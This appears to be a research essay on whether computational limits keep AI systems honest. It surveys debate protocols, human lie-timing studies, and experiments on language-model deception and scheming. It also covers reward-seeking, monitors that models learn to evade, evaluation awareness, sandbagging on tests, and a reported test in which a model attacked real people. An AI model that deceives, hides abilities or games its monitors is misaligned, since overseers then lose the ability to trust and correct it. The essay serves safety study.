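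Suppose that exactly one of ten subclaims is false and that nobody knows which. Bob can beat this obfuscated argument without finding its flaw by saying that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. Alice will probably pick a true one, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1, so she gains very little.

But Bob could say the same about ten subclaims that are all true. Each estimate would again be off by only 0.1, but together they would imply that Alice's correct conclusion is false. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require a true argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the subclaims' probabilities change the conclusion's probability by at most ρε. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10. If 66 of 99 studies support a drug and the conclusion depends only on the majority, ρ is about 4.

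An honest Alice wins if she has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it. If she is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that beats her on average, even when her argument is unstable. So the protocol errs on the safe side, by rejecting some true claims that rest on unstable arguments. In an early version, the main theorem had an error in the definition of stability, which three later co-authors found and fixed.

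The theorem's conditions are strict. With ρ = 4 and a five-level debate, it guarantees that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly in equilibrium only if the stability condition fails on no more than about two questions in a million. Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim on all but about two questions in a million.

Bob's strategy also has to be more complex than Alice's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the effort comparable because, with everything else fixed, it grows only in proportion to the length of the question. But their upper bound also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level, which is about a billion when q is ten. In the 95% example, the accuracy Bob needs multiplies the bound by about another 170 billion. Since this is only an upper bound, he might need much less in practice. The proof also doesn't show how to find his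 strategy, because its construction uses the correct answers. Training would have to find one by other means and keep improving Bob as Alice became more capable.

### Sampling instead of searching

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gave a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support a conclusion, and names 66 that she says do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least about a 26% chance of finding a false claim, even if he knows nothing about the papers. If Alice had named only 50 papers, one false claim could be enough to reverse the majority, and Bob's chance could be as low as 2%.

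In general, Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that every set of errors that would reverse Alice's conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights with the smallest possible sum, ρ, and checks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If errors have reversed Alice's conclusion, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is about 3.9. Li and colleagues show that this smallest sum, known as fractional block sensitivity, equals the ρ in the definition of stability.

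If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise she must divide the chosen subclaim in the same way, and after d levels a person judges what is left. A false answer therefore loses with a probability of at least ρ⁻ᵈ in each run. With a limit of 4 and three levels, this probability is at least 1 in 64, and about 190 runs are enough to catch a false answer with 95% probability. With 99 subclaims per level, checking everything after three levels would take 970,299 judgements.

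This guarantee holds for each question separately, whatever Alice does and however much computing power she has. Bob needs to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which parts are false. Honesty now depends only on the argument having enough slack for a random check to expose a lie, not on the lie being hard to construct.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can query but not inspect. Bob and the judge together must consult human judgement, or Bob's predictions of it, on the order of ρᵈ times. If a proof has 99 steps at each level and all of them are essential, then ρ = 99 and sampling saves nothing.

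Chen and colleagues found a similar limit. They object that debate assumes two equally capable AI systems, at least one with a reason to be truthful, so they return to a single prover that commits to its answers before the verifier checks them. Their method works when errors in a small fraction ε of the human judgements could not change the result. In the version with computational soundness, the verifier needs on the order of 1/ε judgements, or roughly a hundred if ε is 1%. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method can handle every computation that depends on human judgement. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all.

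### Debaters who have to learn from a fallible judge

Even a perfect debate protocol would be only one part of a case for trusting an AI system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. Its argument depends on four claims: that the agent has become good at the debate game, that playing well implies being mostly honest, that the agent will stay about as honest after deployment, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. The theorems about debate mainly address the second claim.

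Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, examined whether debaters would learn the right answers. In their model the debaters do not know in advance how the judge decides, and they learn only from the judge's verdicts. In some cases two debaters who try to defeat each other never learn the right answers, while two who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

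They also doubt that superior computation will be the main advantage of AI systems over people. They argue that no computer is likely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, so a system that appears to do so has probably learned something about which cases arise in practice. If they are right, a guarantee that compares only the two sides' computing power may leave out the most important advantage.

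Lechner and colleagues' most worrying result is that a few wrong verdicts from the judge can cause many mistakes by the learner. In ordinary online learning, k wrong labels lead to only slightly more than k wrong predictions when k is large. They constructed debate problems in which a learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts force it to make a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. If d is 20, ten wrong verdicts could cause roughly 200 wrong answers. This applies to every learner, however much computing power it has.

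## Whether lying costs people and AI models extra computation

The argument that limited computation keeps agents honest depends on honesty taking less computation than lying. That seems plausible, because an honest witness only has to remember what happened, while a liar has to invent a story, keep it consistent with what other people know and avoid letting the truth slip out. Psychologists have tested the idea by timing people's answers. The evidence on language models is newer and much more limited.

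### How much longer people take to lie

In a typical experiment, participants answer simple questions on a computer, pressing a key to tell the truth or lie as instructed. *Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) combined 114 studies that measured response times by computer, with a total of 3,307 participants. Lies took about 1.05 standard deviations longer than truthful answers, after a correction for studies that probably went unpublished. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 a large effect. Truthful answers did not take significantly longer than lies in any of the 114 studies.

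The difference looks much smaller in seconds. *When deception becomes easy* reports an experiment in which 68 people took an average of 1.41 seconds to answer truthfully and 1.58 seconds to lie. An extra sixth of a second would not deter anyone from a lie worth telling.

The delay could still matter if it exposed the liar, since a higher risk of detection lowers G. *Memory‐Based Deception Detection* describes an experiment in which people committed a mock crime and were then asked whether they recognized its details. From the response times, the researchers correctly identified 89% of the guilty participants. But this method is easy to beat. Suchotzki and colleagues also combined 17 studies in which participants knew how the test worked or how to defeat it, for instance by slowing down their truthful answers. In these studies, the difference in response time between lies and truthful answers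 fell to 0.13 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant.

In ordinary interviews, lying delays people's answers only slightly. Two older meta-analyses that Suchotzki and colleagues cite put the delay at 0.02 and 0.13 standard deviations, and a third, which *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* cites, put it at about 0.18. Suchotzki and colleagues attribute the low figures they cite to poor measurement, because interviewers often used stopwatches, asked few questions and did not tell people to answer quickly. The delay may also be small because people who expect an interview prepare their lies in advance.

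In most of these experiments, researchers also tell people when to lie, whereas a strategic liar decides for herself. In *Telling Lies*, Williams, Bott and colleagues (2013) showed participants a coloured square and had them either name its colour or claim it was a different one. The gap between lies and truths was larger when the researchers told people to lie than when people chose to. The standard experiments may therefore overstate the extra computation needed for a lie that someone wants to tell.

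Williams and colleagues also found that the gap was larger when participants had two or three possible lies to choose from instead of one. This is about as close as the response-time studies come to measuring F, the computation needed to find a deception. But choosing a wrong colour to name is very easy, so the result is little help in estimating how long it takes to invent a good alibi.

How much harder lying is than telling the truth also depends on practice. In the experiment with 68 people, one group lied often, another seldom, and a third about half the time. When nothing reminded participants of their task, lying was harder for those who seldom did it. When a cue reminded them, the extra difficulty was about the same in all three groups. Suchotzki and colleagues describe a related theory, which predicts that a particular lie gets easier the more often the liar has rehearsed it. A fraudster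 who has told the same story to fifty customers probably needs very little extra effort to tell it again.

If lying uses scarce mental capacity, giving people a second task, such as remembering a number, should slow their lies more than their truthful answers. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?*, by Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues, combined 21 studies of this kind, with 792 participants in total, and found no evidence of this effect. The second task slowed the truthful answers, which slightly narrowed the gap in response time between lies and truths.

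### Whether people lie more when they have no time to think

Shaul Shalvi, Ori Eldar and Yoella Bereby-Meyer reported in 2012 that people in a hurry lied more, the opposite of what we would expect if lying took more thought than honesty. Their participants rolled a die in private and earned more money for reporting a higher number. Honest reports average 3.5, so a clearly higher group average means that some people lied.

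In one experiment, participants rolled a die three times but had to report only the first roll. A person who rolls a two and then a five may find it easy to justify reporting the five. Participants lied even without time pressure, and they lied more when they had to answer quickly. In the other experiment, they rolled only once and so had no such excuse. Those with a tight time limit still lied, while those with no limit appeared honest. Shalvi and his co-authors concluded that people are inclined to serve themselves and need time to overcome this.

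Each experiment had only 72 participants. Sophie Van der Cruyssen and colleagues later repeated the second experiment twice, publishing their plans in advance so that they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. The first replication tested 428 people in large groups. The second tested 297 in small groups, which was closer to the original procedure. Time pressure did not increase cheating in either. They calculated that the first replication's results were about 16 times as likely if time pressure had no effect as if it had one. For the second replication, the figure was about ten times.

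A broader 2019 meta-analysis by Nils Köbis and colleagues covered time pressure and other ways of making people rely on intuition, such as giving them a second task. Across 73 comparisons with 12,711 participants, the effect depended on who lost from the lie. When the loser was abstract, such as a research budget, relying on intuition raised the odds of lying by about 46%, which would, for example, raise the share of liars from 40% to about 49%. When the lie hurt a particular person, relying on intuition made no significant difference. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people have an intuitive reluctance to harm others, which cancels out the temptation to lie. But they had few studies with a particular victim, and the results varied widely.

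But in 2017 Valerio Capraro reported that time pressure made people more honest in a game where they could mislead another player for money. It is still unclear whether time pressure makes people more or less honest on average, and the answer probably depends on the situation. The evidence does not support a general rule that people with too little time to think will tell the truth.

This is compatible with the finding that lies take longer. The response-time studies measure how long people take to produce a lie, mostly after being told to. In the die experiments, producing a lie takes no effort because any higher number will do, so people only have to decide whether to lie. They can use extra time to reflect on whether lying is wrong, which may make them more honest, or to calculate the gain, which may not have that effect.

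### Language models that reason better

In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) tested eight models in simple games with two options, A and B. In the main game, a version of matching pennies, the model secretly chose an option and sent the other player a message in its own words before the other player chose. The instructions did not mention deception. Taylor and Bergen counted a message as deceptive if it said the model had chosen one option when it had chosen the other.

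They played each version of the game 144 times with each model. In one variation, the other player chose before the model sent its message, so lying could achieve nothing. In another, the prompt included the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong". The table shows the share of games in which each model lied and its score on MATH, a standard test of mathematical reasoning.

| Model | MATH score | Lies when they could help | Lies when they could not | Lies after the reminder |
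|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7b | 28% | 5% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 41% | 28% | 9% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku | 41% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama 3 70b | 50% | 49% | 17% | 40% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 53% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus | 61% | 22% | 3% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70b | Not comparable | 28% | 3% | 10% |

Five of the eight models lied significantly more when the lie could affect the other player's choice, which suggests that they were responding to incentives rather than simply making mistakes.

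The evidence that better reasoners lie more is weaker. Taylor and Bergen tested three correlations between a model's MATH score and how much more it lied when lying was useful. Only the one comparing matching pennies with a cooperative game called stag hunt was statistically significant. That correlation was 0.81, but it was based on only seven models, and leaving out Claude Opus reduces it to about 0.62, which is not significant. The correlation between the MATH score and how often a model lied in matching pennies is about 0.54, which could easily be chance with so few models. Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku had almost the same score, yet one lied in 28% of the games and the other in 1%.

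Taylor and Bergen call this weak evidence. They suggest that smaller models may fail to recognize when a lie would be useful and, more speculatively, that safety training may work less well on larger models. Only the first explanation would support the idea that a lack of reasoning keeps models honest. In either case, the lie itself took almost no extra computation, because the model only had to name the other letter.

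In 2025 Richard Ren and colleagues compared larger and smaller models more directly, using a new benchmark called MASK. They first asked each model neutral questions to find out what it believed, then pressured it to say something else. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest about them. This finding is much weaker than a claim that scale makes models deceptive.

Isolating the effect of reasoning requires varying how much a single model reasons. Experiments along these lines have produced conflicting results. Taylor and Bergen cite work by Thilo Hagendorff in which asking models to reason step by step increased deception in some models. But in September 2025 OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that reasoning could also help. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a written set of principles against deception before it acted. The rate of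 covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information, fell from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. The content of the reasoning seems to have mattered more than the amount, although the training also changed the model itself.

These results count against the claim in *AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), that reasoning and deception are too closely linked for anyone to remove the deception without damaging the model's core intelligence. The survey is right that a deceiver must be able to perceive the situation, plan and carry out the plan. But a model can have these abilities without always using them to deceive. A single sentence about morality was enough to stop GPT-4 Turbo from lying in matching pennies, and it is hard to see how that sentence could have damaged the model's ability to reason.

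### What the agent believes about being caught

Some of the drop in o3's covert actions may have come from the model's belief that it was being tested rather than from greater honesty. After the training, its reasoning more often mentioned the possibility of a test, and OpenAI and Apollo Research found that this awareness itself made covert actions less common.

In the inequality, such beliefs affect G. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, analyse an agent that has to estimate this risk. In their example, an honest action earns 10 points, a successful deception earns 100, and a deception that somebody detects loses 100. If the agent believes that the probability of detection is θ, it expects to earn

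100(1 − θ) − 100θ = 100 − 200θ

from deceiving. This is less than 10 only if θ is above 45%. In general, if success is worth S, honesty H and failure L, the threshold is (S − H)/(S − L).

Xu and colleagues assume that the agent can hold only a limited range of beliefs. For instance, it might be unable to believe that the risk is above 10%, whatever it sees. The agent learns from the result each time it deceives, and its belief settles at the point in its range closest to the truth. They then prove what happens in the long run if the true risk is above the threshold, so that deception is not actually worthwhile.

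If the agent's whole range lies below 45%, it never stops deceiving. Even if somebody detects nine in ten of its deceptions, it concludes that the risk is 10% and expects to earn 80 points from the next one. If its whole range lies above 45%, it is always honest. If the range includes 45%, its behavior is less stable. When it deceives, it learns that the risk is too high and stops. But once it is honest, it gets no more evidence about detection, so nothing prevents it from becoming optimistic and trying again.

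Xu and colleagues tested this on six models, including versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-5. Each model played 50 rounds and could see the results of the last ten. The prompts described the risk of detection as very low, very high or somewhere between 10% and 60%, while the true risk varied from zero to 100%.

Models given the low-risk prompt deceived nearly every time, even when detection was almost certain, while those given the high-risk prompt almost never did, even when there was no risk. With the intermediate prompt, models deceived less as the true risk rose, but often did not stop completely once it passed 45%.

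The prompts told the models what to believe, which makes the two extreme results less surprising. A model that ignored ten detections in a row may have been following its instructions, so the experiment does not show that training gives models such rigid beliefs. It does support the narrower point that better monitoring deters an agent only if the agent finds out about it and can believe it.

More computing power could help an agent estimate the risk of detection more accurately. That would make it more honest if it had been underestimating the risk, and less honest if it had been overestimating it. If a developer relies on a model overestimating the risk, that safeguard could therefore weaken as the model gets more computing power.

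### Whether training removes deceivers because they are slower

Even if lying takes a finished model little extra computation, that extra computation might still affect which model training produces. The concern is that training will produce a schemer, a model that behaves well in training only because this helps it pursue another goal later. Like an honest model, a schemer has to work out what its trainers want, but it also has to remember its own goal, connect that goal to good behaviour, and watch for a chance to act on it. If training favours models that use less computation, it might favour an honest model over a schemer.

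One way to make this precise is a speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002. A prior gives each possible program a weight before any evidence comes in. A simplicity prior gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so every extra bit halves it. A speed prior also penalizes running time, t, so that the weight is roughly

2^(−ℓ) / t

A program that takes twice as long to run therefore loses as much weight as one that is a single bit longer. This makes the penalty for scheming very mild. Suppose a schemer's extra thinking makes it run 1% longer than an honest model. If the two programs are the same length, the schemer has 99% of the honest model's weight. If the schemer's program is one bit shorter, it has nearly twice the honest model's weight.

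A schemer's program could well be a little shorter than an honest model's, a possibility Joe Carlsmith discusses in his 2023 report on scheming. An honest model needs a goal that matches what its trainers want, which may be complicated to specify. Almost any ambitious long-term goal would give a model a reason to scheme, so training could produce a schemer with a simple goal.

In 2018, Paul Christiano posed a stricter version of the question by asking whether the smallest circuit that performs some task well could have a part that pursues a goal of its own. A circuit is a fixed network of logic gates that all run on every input, so its size measures both the length of the program and the amount of computation.

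One argument for why the smallest circuit for a task could not contain a schemer is that the schemer would have to reason from its own goal to the conclusion that it should perform the task well. Replacing this reasoning with its conclusion would save gates, so the circuit would not have been the smallest. This works only if the scheming can be removed without damaging the useful parts. If the schemer uses the same gates to plan its own future and to plan how to do the task, removing them might break the circuit.

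Evan Hubinger argued in 2019 that the smallest circuit for some tasks would be deceptive. These tasks are so varied that the smallest circuit must search for a way to solve each one, and that search can find a deceptive solution. His argument relies on assumptions about which tasks exist and does not show that such tasks are common, but it makes it unlikely that anyone will prove minimal circuits safe without further conditions.

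A proof would also have limited practical use, because nobody trains AI systems by searching for the smallest circuit. Developers choose the size of a neural network in advance, and a standard network does the same amount of calculation for each word it produces, whether or not some of that calculation goes into scheming. A schemer is at a disadvantage only if the network has too little capacity for both the scheming and the task, or if the scheming requires extra written reasoning and the trainers penalize length.

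Carlsmith accepts that scheming takes extra reasoning, but he expects the amount to be small compared with everything else an advanced model has to work out. A model doesn't need to derive its whole plan again for every task, just as an employee who works hard only to get a good reference can remember her reason without going through her career plans every morning. If a model writes 10,000 words of reasoning to solve a programming problem and uses 50 of them to remind itself that good work serves its plan, the reminder takes up half a percent of its reasoning. Taking many other considerations into account, Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% that standard training methods would produce a schemer, if the model was advanced enough to plan and to understand its own situation.

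Defenders of the speed argument can reply that a small disadvantage adds up over millions of training steps, which is true if it is consistent and nothing outweighs it. They can also propose increasing the disadvantage, for example by deducting 0.001 points of reward for every word of reasoning. The schemer would then lose 0.05 points on each problem for those 50 words. But it would lose about ten points for the honest reasoning, so the deduction would push the model to shorten both. It might keep the scheming and skip some of the checks on its answer.

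### Which strategies training favours

Researchers have recently begun to measure how behaviours spread in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the better attempts. Their work suggests that a behaviour's spread depends on how it relates to reward, and that the amount of computation it takes matters only if it changes the reward.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its basic form, the equation sets the change in a trait's average level equal to the covariance between the trait and relative success. In a toy experiment, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but training also affected a second trait. That trait became more common when it tended to occur alongside high quality, and rarer when it tended to occur alongside low quality. So if deceptive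 reasoning goes together with high rewards, it can spread even though nobody rewards the deception itself, and even if it takes extra work.

A behaviour also has to occur before training can reinforce it. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each batch of training raises the log-weight of a behaviour, which is a measure of how strongly the model tends towards it, by an amount proportional to

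π × Ā

Here π is the fraction of attempts that show the behaviour, and Ā is how much better than average those attempts score. If two behaviours have the same Ā, but one appears in a tenth of attempts and the other in a thousandth, training initially reinforces the more common one a hundred times as fast. A related equation for the reward, fitted to a single training run, predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

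Limited ability can keep training from reinforcing deception, but only temporarily. A model that cannot produce a useful deception never tries one, so training has nothing to reinforce. Once a more capable model occasionally deceives and gets a better score, the same training starts to make deception more common.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader will reward and does that.

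Varied training favors reward-seeking over habits that suit only one task. Suppose training consists of a million attempts. If they all involve the same task, a habit that suits it can earn rewards on every attempt. If they are spread evenly over a thousand tasks, that habit can earn rewards on only a thousand attempts, while reward-seeking can still earn them on all million. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough. The variety needed grows roughly as a power of how rare reward-seeking was at the start.

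Reward-seeking takes extra reasoning, since the AI has to reason about the grader as well as the task. If these models are right, training can favour it anyway, which contradicts the idea that training always favours the strategy that needs the least reasoning.

A reward-seeker will be honest as long as the grader rewards honesty and can recognize it, but it has a reason to deceive whenever a false answer scores better.

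The evidence on whether ordinary training produces reward-seekers is mixed. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI described a test that uses artificial documents to teach a model that its grader wants one thing and its users or developers want another. They applied it to versions of o3 from different stages of training, and the later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning does not automatically produce reward-seeking, though one failed replication on a different model does not refute the original result.

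How well the grader detects dishonesty may therefore matter more than how much effort dishonesty takes. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks and penalties when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose that completing a task earns one point, that a forbidden shortcut raises the chance of completing it from 50% to 90%, and that getting caught costs two points. If the monitor catches a fraction q of violations, the shortcut changes the expected reward by

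0.4 − 2q

Breaking the rules is advantageous whenever the monitor catches fewer than 20% of violations. Baum argues that a model trained this way can come to treat safety rules as obstacles. Separate training in good behaviour may not solve the problem, because a model that can distinguish the two kinds of training may learn to follow the rules in only one of them.

Baum also points out that more training can make a model better at evading the monitor. If the monitor in this example catches 30% of violations at first, the shortcut loses 0.2 points on average, so training discourages it. If the model's violations become harder to spot and the monitor catches only 10%, the shortcut gains 0.2 points on average, so training encourages it.

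## Safety cases that rest on a model's limits, and what scaling does to them

If a developer cannot be sure that training has produced an honest model, it can try to show that the model is not capable enough to do serious harm, whatever its goals. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. Because it relies on a hard limit, it doesn't require knowing what the model would gain by deceiving people. This helps because a model's capabilities are much easier to test than its goals. However, the argument fails once models become capable enough to do serious harm.

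### Where inability fits among safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possible arguments into four types:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control:** measures such as monitoring would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could cause a catastrophe but would not.
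- **Deference:** the system is too powerful for people to assess, but credible AI advisers judge it safe.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would first base their safety cases on inability, for example by showing that a system had not crossed certain capability thresholds. It also predicted that systems would eventually cross those thresholds, so developers would need a different main argument just as the stakes were rising.

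*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways a model could cause serious damage. For each one, it picks tasks that the model would have to be able to do and tests the model on them. If the model fails, the developer concludes that it could not cause the damage.

This reasoning can go wrong if the developer misses a way of causing damage, or if the test tasks are harder than causing real damage. The model may also improve after the test. Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques for improving a finished model, such as giving it tools, and estimated in 2023 that most of them raised its scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. A developer therefore needs a wide margin between what the model can do and what would be dangerous.

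### Tests of stealth and situational awareness

The best-known tests for deception come from Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who published them in May 2025. Five of the tests measure stealth, the ability to reason about oversight and get around it. Eleven measure situational awareness, a model's ability to reason about itself, its surroundings and how people are using it. Phuong and colleagues argued that a model needs both abilities to deceive its developers successfully, and that a model that fails the tests is therefore almost certainly unable to do severe harm this way. None of the models they tested had a worrying level of either ability.

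A model without situational awareness cannot complete the search that F measures in the inequality, because it can't tell when a deception would benefit it. Keeping up the deception, which K measures, requires stealth.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a more cautious claim about the company's models of July 2026, concluding that they are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, covert capabilities are the ability to intentionally undermine the mechanisms Anthropic uses to oversee its models. The summary calls the report's conclusion the most important claim in Anthropic's case, because many of the others depend on it. Anthropic takes the fact that it has not seen certain kinds of serious misbehaviour as evidence that they are rare, which makes sense only if the models could not have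 hidden them.

A calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose a developer thinks, before any monitoring, that there is a 20% chance its model has a dangerous hidden tendency. If monitoring would reveal such a tendency 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If monitoring would reveal it only 40% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 13%.

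Anthropic acknowledges that its safety case could fail if the models have stronger covert capabilities or recognize tests more often than the company believes, or if their abilities change suddenly with scale.

The conclusion has not changed for newer models. In November 2026, Anthropic still rated the risk from misalignment as low in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its report on tests of the model, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). There is also some support from outside the laboratory. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) observed that recent incidents left plenty of evidence behind, so current systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers.

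### An outside review

In October 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of Anthropic's argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to give the models good aims.

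METR described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

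METR and Anthropic both concluded that the risk was low, but on METR's reasoning that conclusion might not hold for the next model. If the risk was low mostly because the model's capabilities were limited, every increase in capability reduces the margin of safety, whereas a more capable model with the same safeguards might still be fairly safe if those safeguards were the main reason for the low risk.

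METR found signs of a shrinking margin for a related risk, that AI systems will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk of this kind but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Models that suspect a test

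An inability argument holds only if the model performs as well as it can when tested. A model that succeeds at a test of deception has shown that it can deceive, but one that fails may be incapable or may have detected the test and deliberately underperformed.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

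Recognizing a test is a form of situational awareness, which Phuong and colleagues regarded as one of the two abilities a model needs to deceive successfully. A developer can hardly argue that a model lacks this awareness if the model suspects a test almost every time it faces one.

Second, the result makes failures harder to interpret. Suppose a model could succeed at a dangerous task every time but deliberately failed whenever it suspected a test. If it suspected a test in 96% of attempts, it would succeed in about two of 50. An evaluator could easily attribute those two successes to luck and conclude that the model is incapable of the task.

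The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. It comes from tests of conduct, and a model might be less likely to suspect a test that looks like an ordinary programming problem. The figure also doesn't show that the model can distinguish tests from real work, because it might suspect a test in 96% of its ordinary tasks too. But suppose that one task in a hundred is a test, and that the model suspects a test in 96% of tests and only 2% of ordinary tasks. Among the tasks that raise no suspicion, only about one in 2,400 would be a test, so evaluators would almost never see how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

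Anthropic has tried to measure whether its models' suspicion that they are being tested affects what they do. An investigator examines the model's internal activity while it works, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A score of 6 or more means the internal signs of suspicion were connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, Claude Opus 5.5 in 36%, and the earlier Opus 5 in 32%. cheema objects that the system card barely estimates how the model's behaviour changed, or even whether it got better or worse.

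One way evaluators can deal with the problem is to give good behaviour less weight than bad when a model suspects a test. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated repeats of the test. In these, the model often argued, for invalid reasons, that its targets were not real. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation.

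Evaluators can also train a model on a task before testing it. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues built models that hid an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations often brought out the ability without the password. This is encouraging, but a model trained to hide an ability may be easier to unlock than one that hides it for its own reasons. The method also requires good demonstrations, which may not exist for tasks that people cannot do well.

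### Limits that move quickly

Supervisors also rely on a more directly computational limit, which is how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning. To solve a problem harder than that, the model has to write out reasoning that others can read, which limits how much it can plan in private.

AISI measured this limit with mathematics problems, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing down any steps, the best of the earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about six minutes, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take about 40 minutes. Recent models were also better at controlling what they wrote when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These results mean that K has fallen but is still above zero.

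In the technical report on this work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Developers will therefore have to rely less on what their models can't do. This doesn't mean that more capable models will choose to lie, since larger models have not proved consistently less honest.

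### How long a cost barrier lasts

If the barrier is a price and the price of computation falls steadily, one can calculate when the barrier will disappear. Suppose that finding a deception costs C today, that the deception is worth G, and that the price of computation halves every h months. After t months the search costs

C × 2^(−t/h)

The search becomes worthwhile when this falls to G, so that 2^(t/h) = C/G. Taking logarithms gives

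t = h × log₂(C/G)

Even a search that costs 1,024 times as much as the deception is worth stops being a deterrent once its cost has halved ten times, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰.

How long ten halvings take depends on which price matters. In 2022 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation a dollar buys on graphics processors doubles about every two and a half years. In March 2025 it estimated that the price of a given level of performance from language models was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, with a median of 50.

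| Price | Time to halve | How long the barrier lasts if C/G = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation on graphics processors | 30 months | 25 years |
| Language-model performance, slowest fall | 3.8 months | About 3 years |
| Language-model performance, median fall | 2.1 months | About 21 months |
| Language-model performance, fastest fall | 1.2 months | About 1 year |

The first row applies to a search by a fixed method, such as trying every possible ballot. The others apply to a search that takes the sort of reasoning a language model can do, because its cost falls with better models and better programming as well as with cheaper hardware. Working out a convincing lie is probably closer to the second kind of search. These prices may fall more slowly in future, or faster. Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that AI already speeds up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. If the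 price of a given level of performance fell 1.9 times as fast as a result, the 21 months would shrink to 11.

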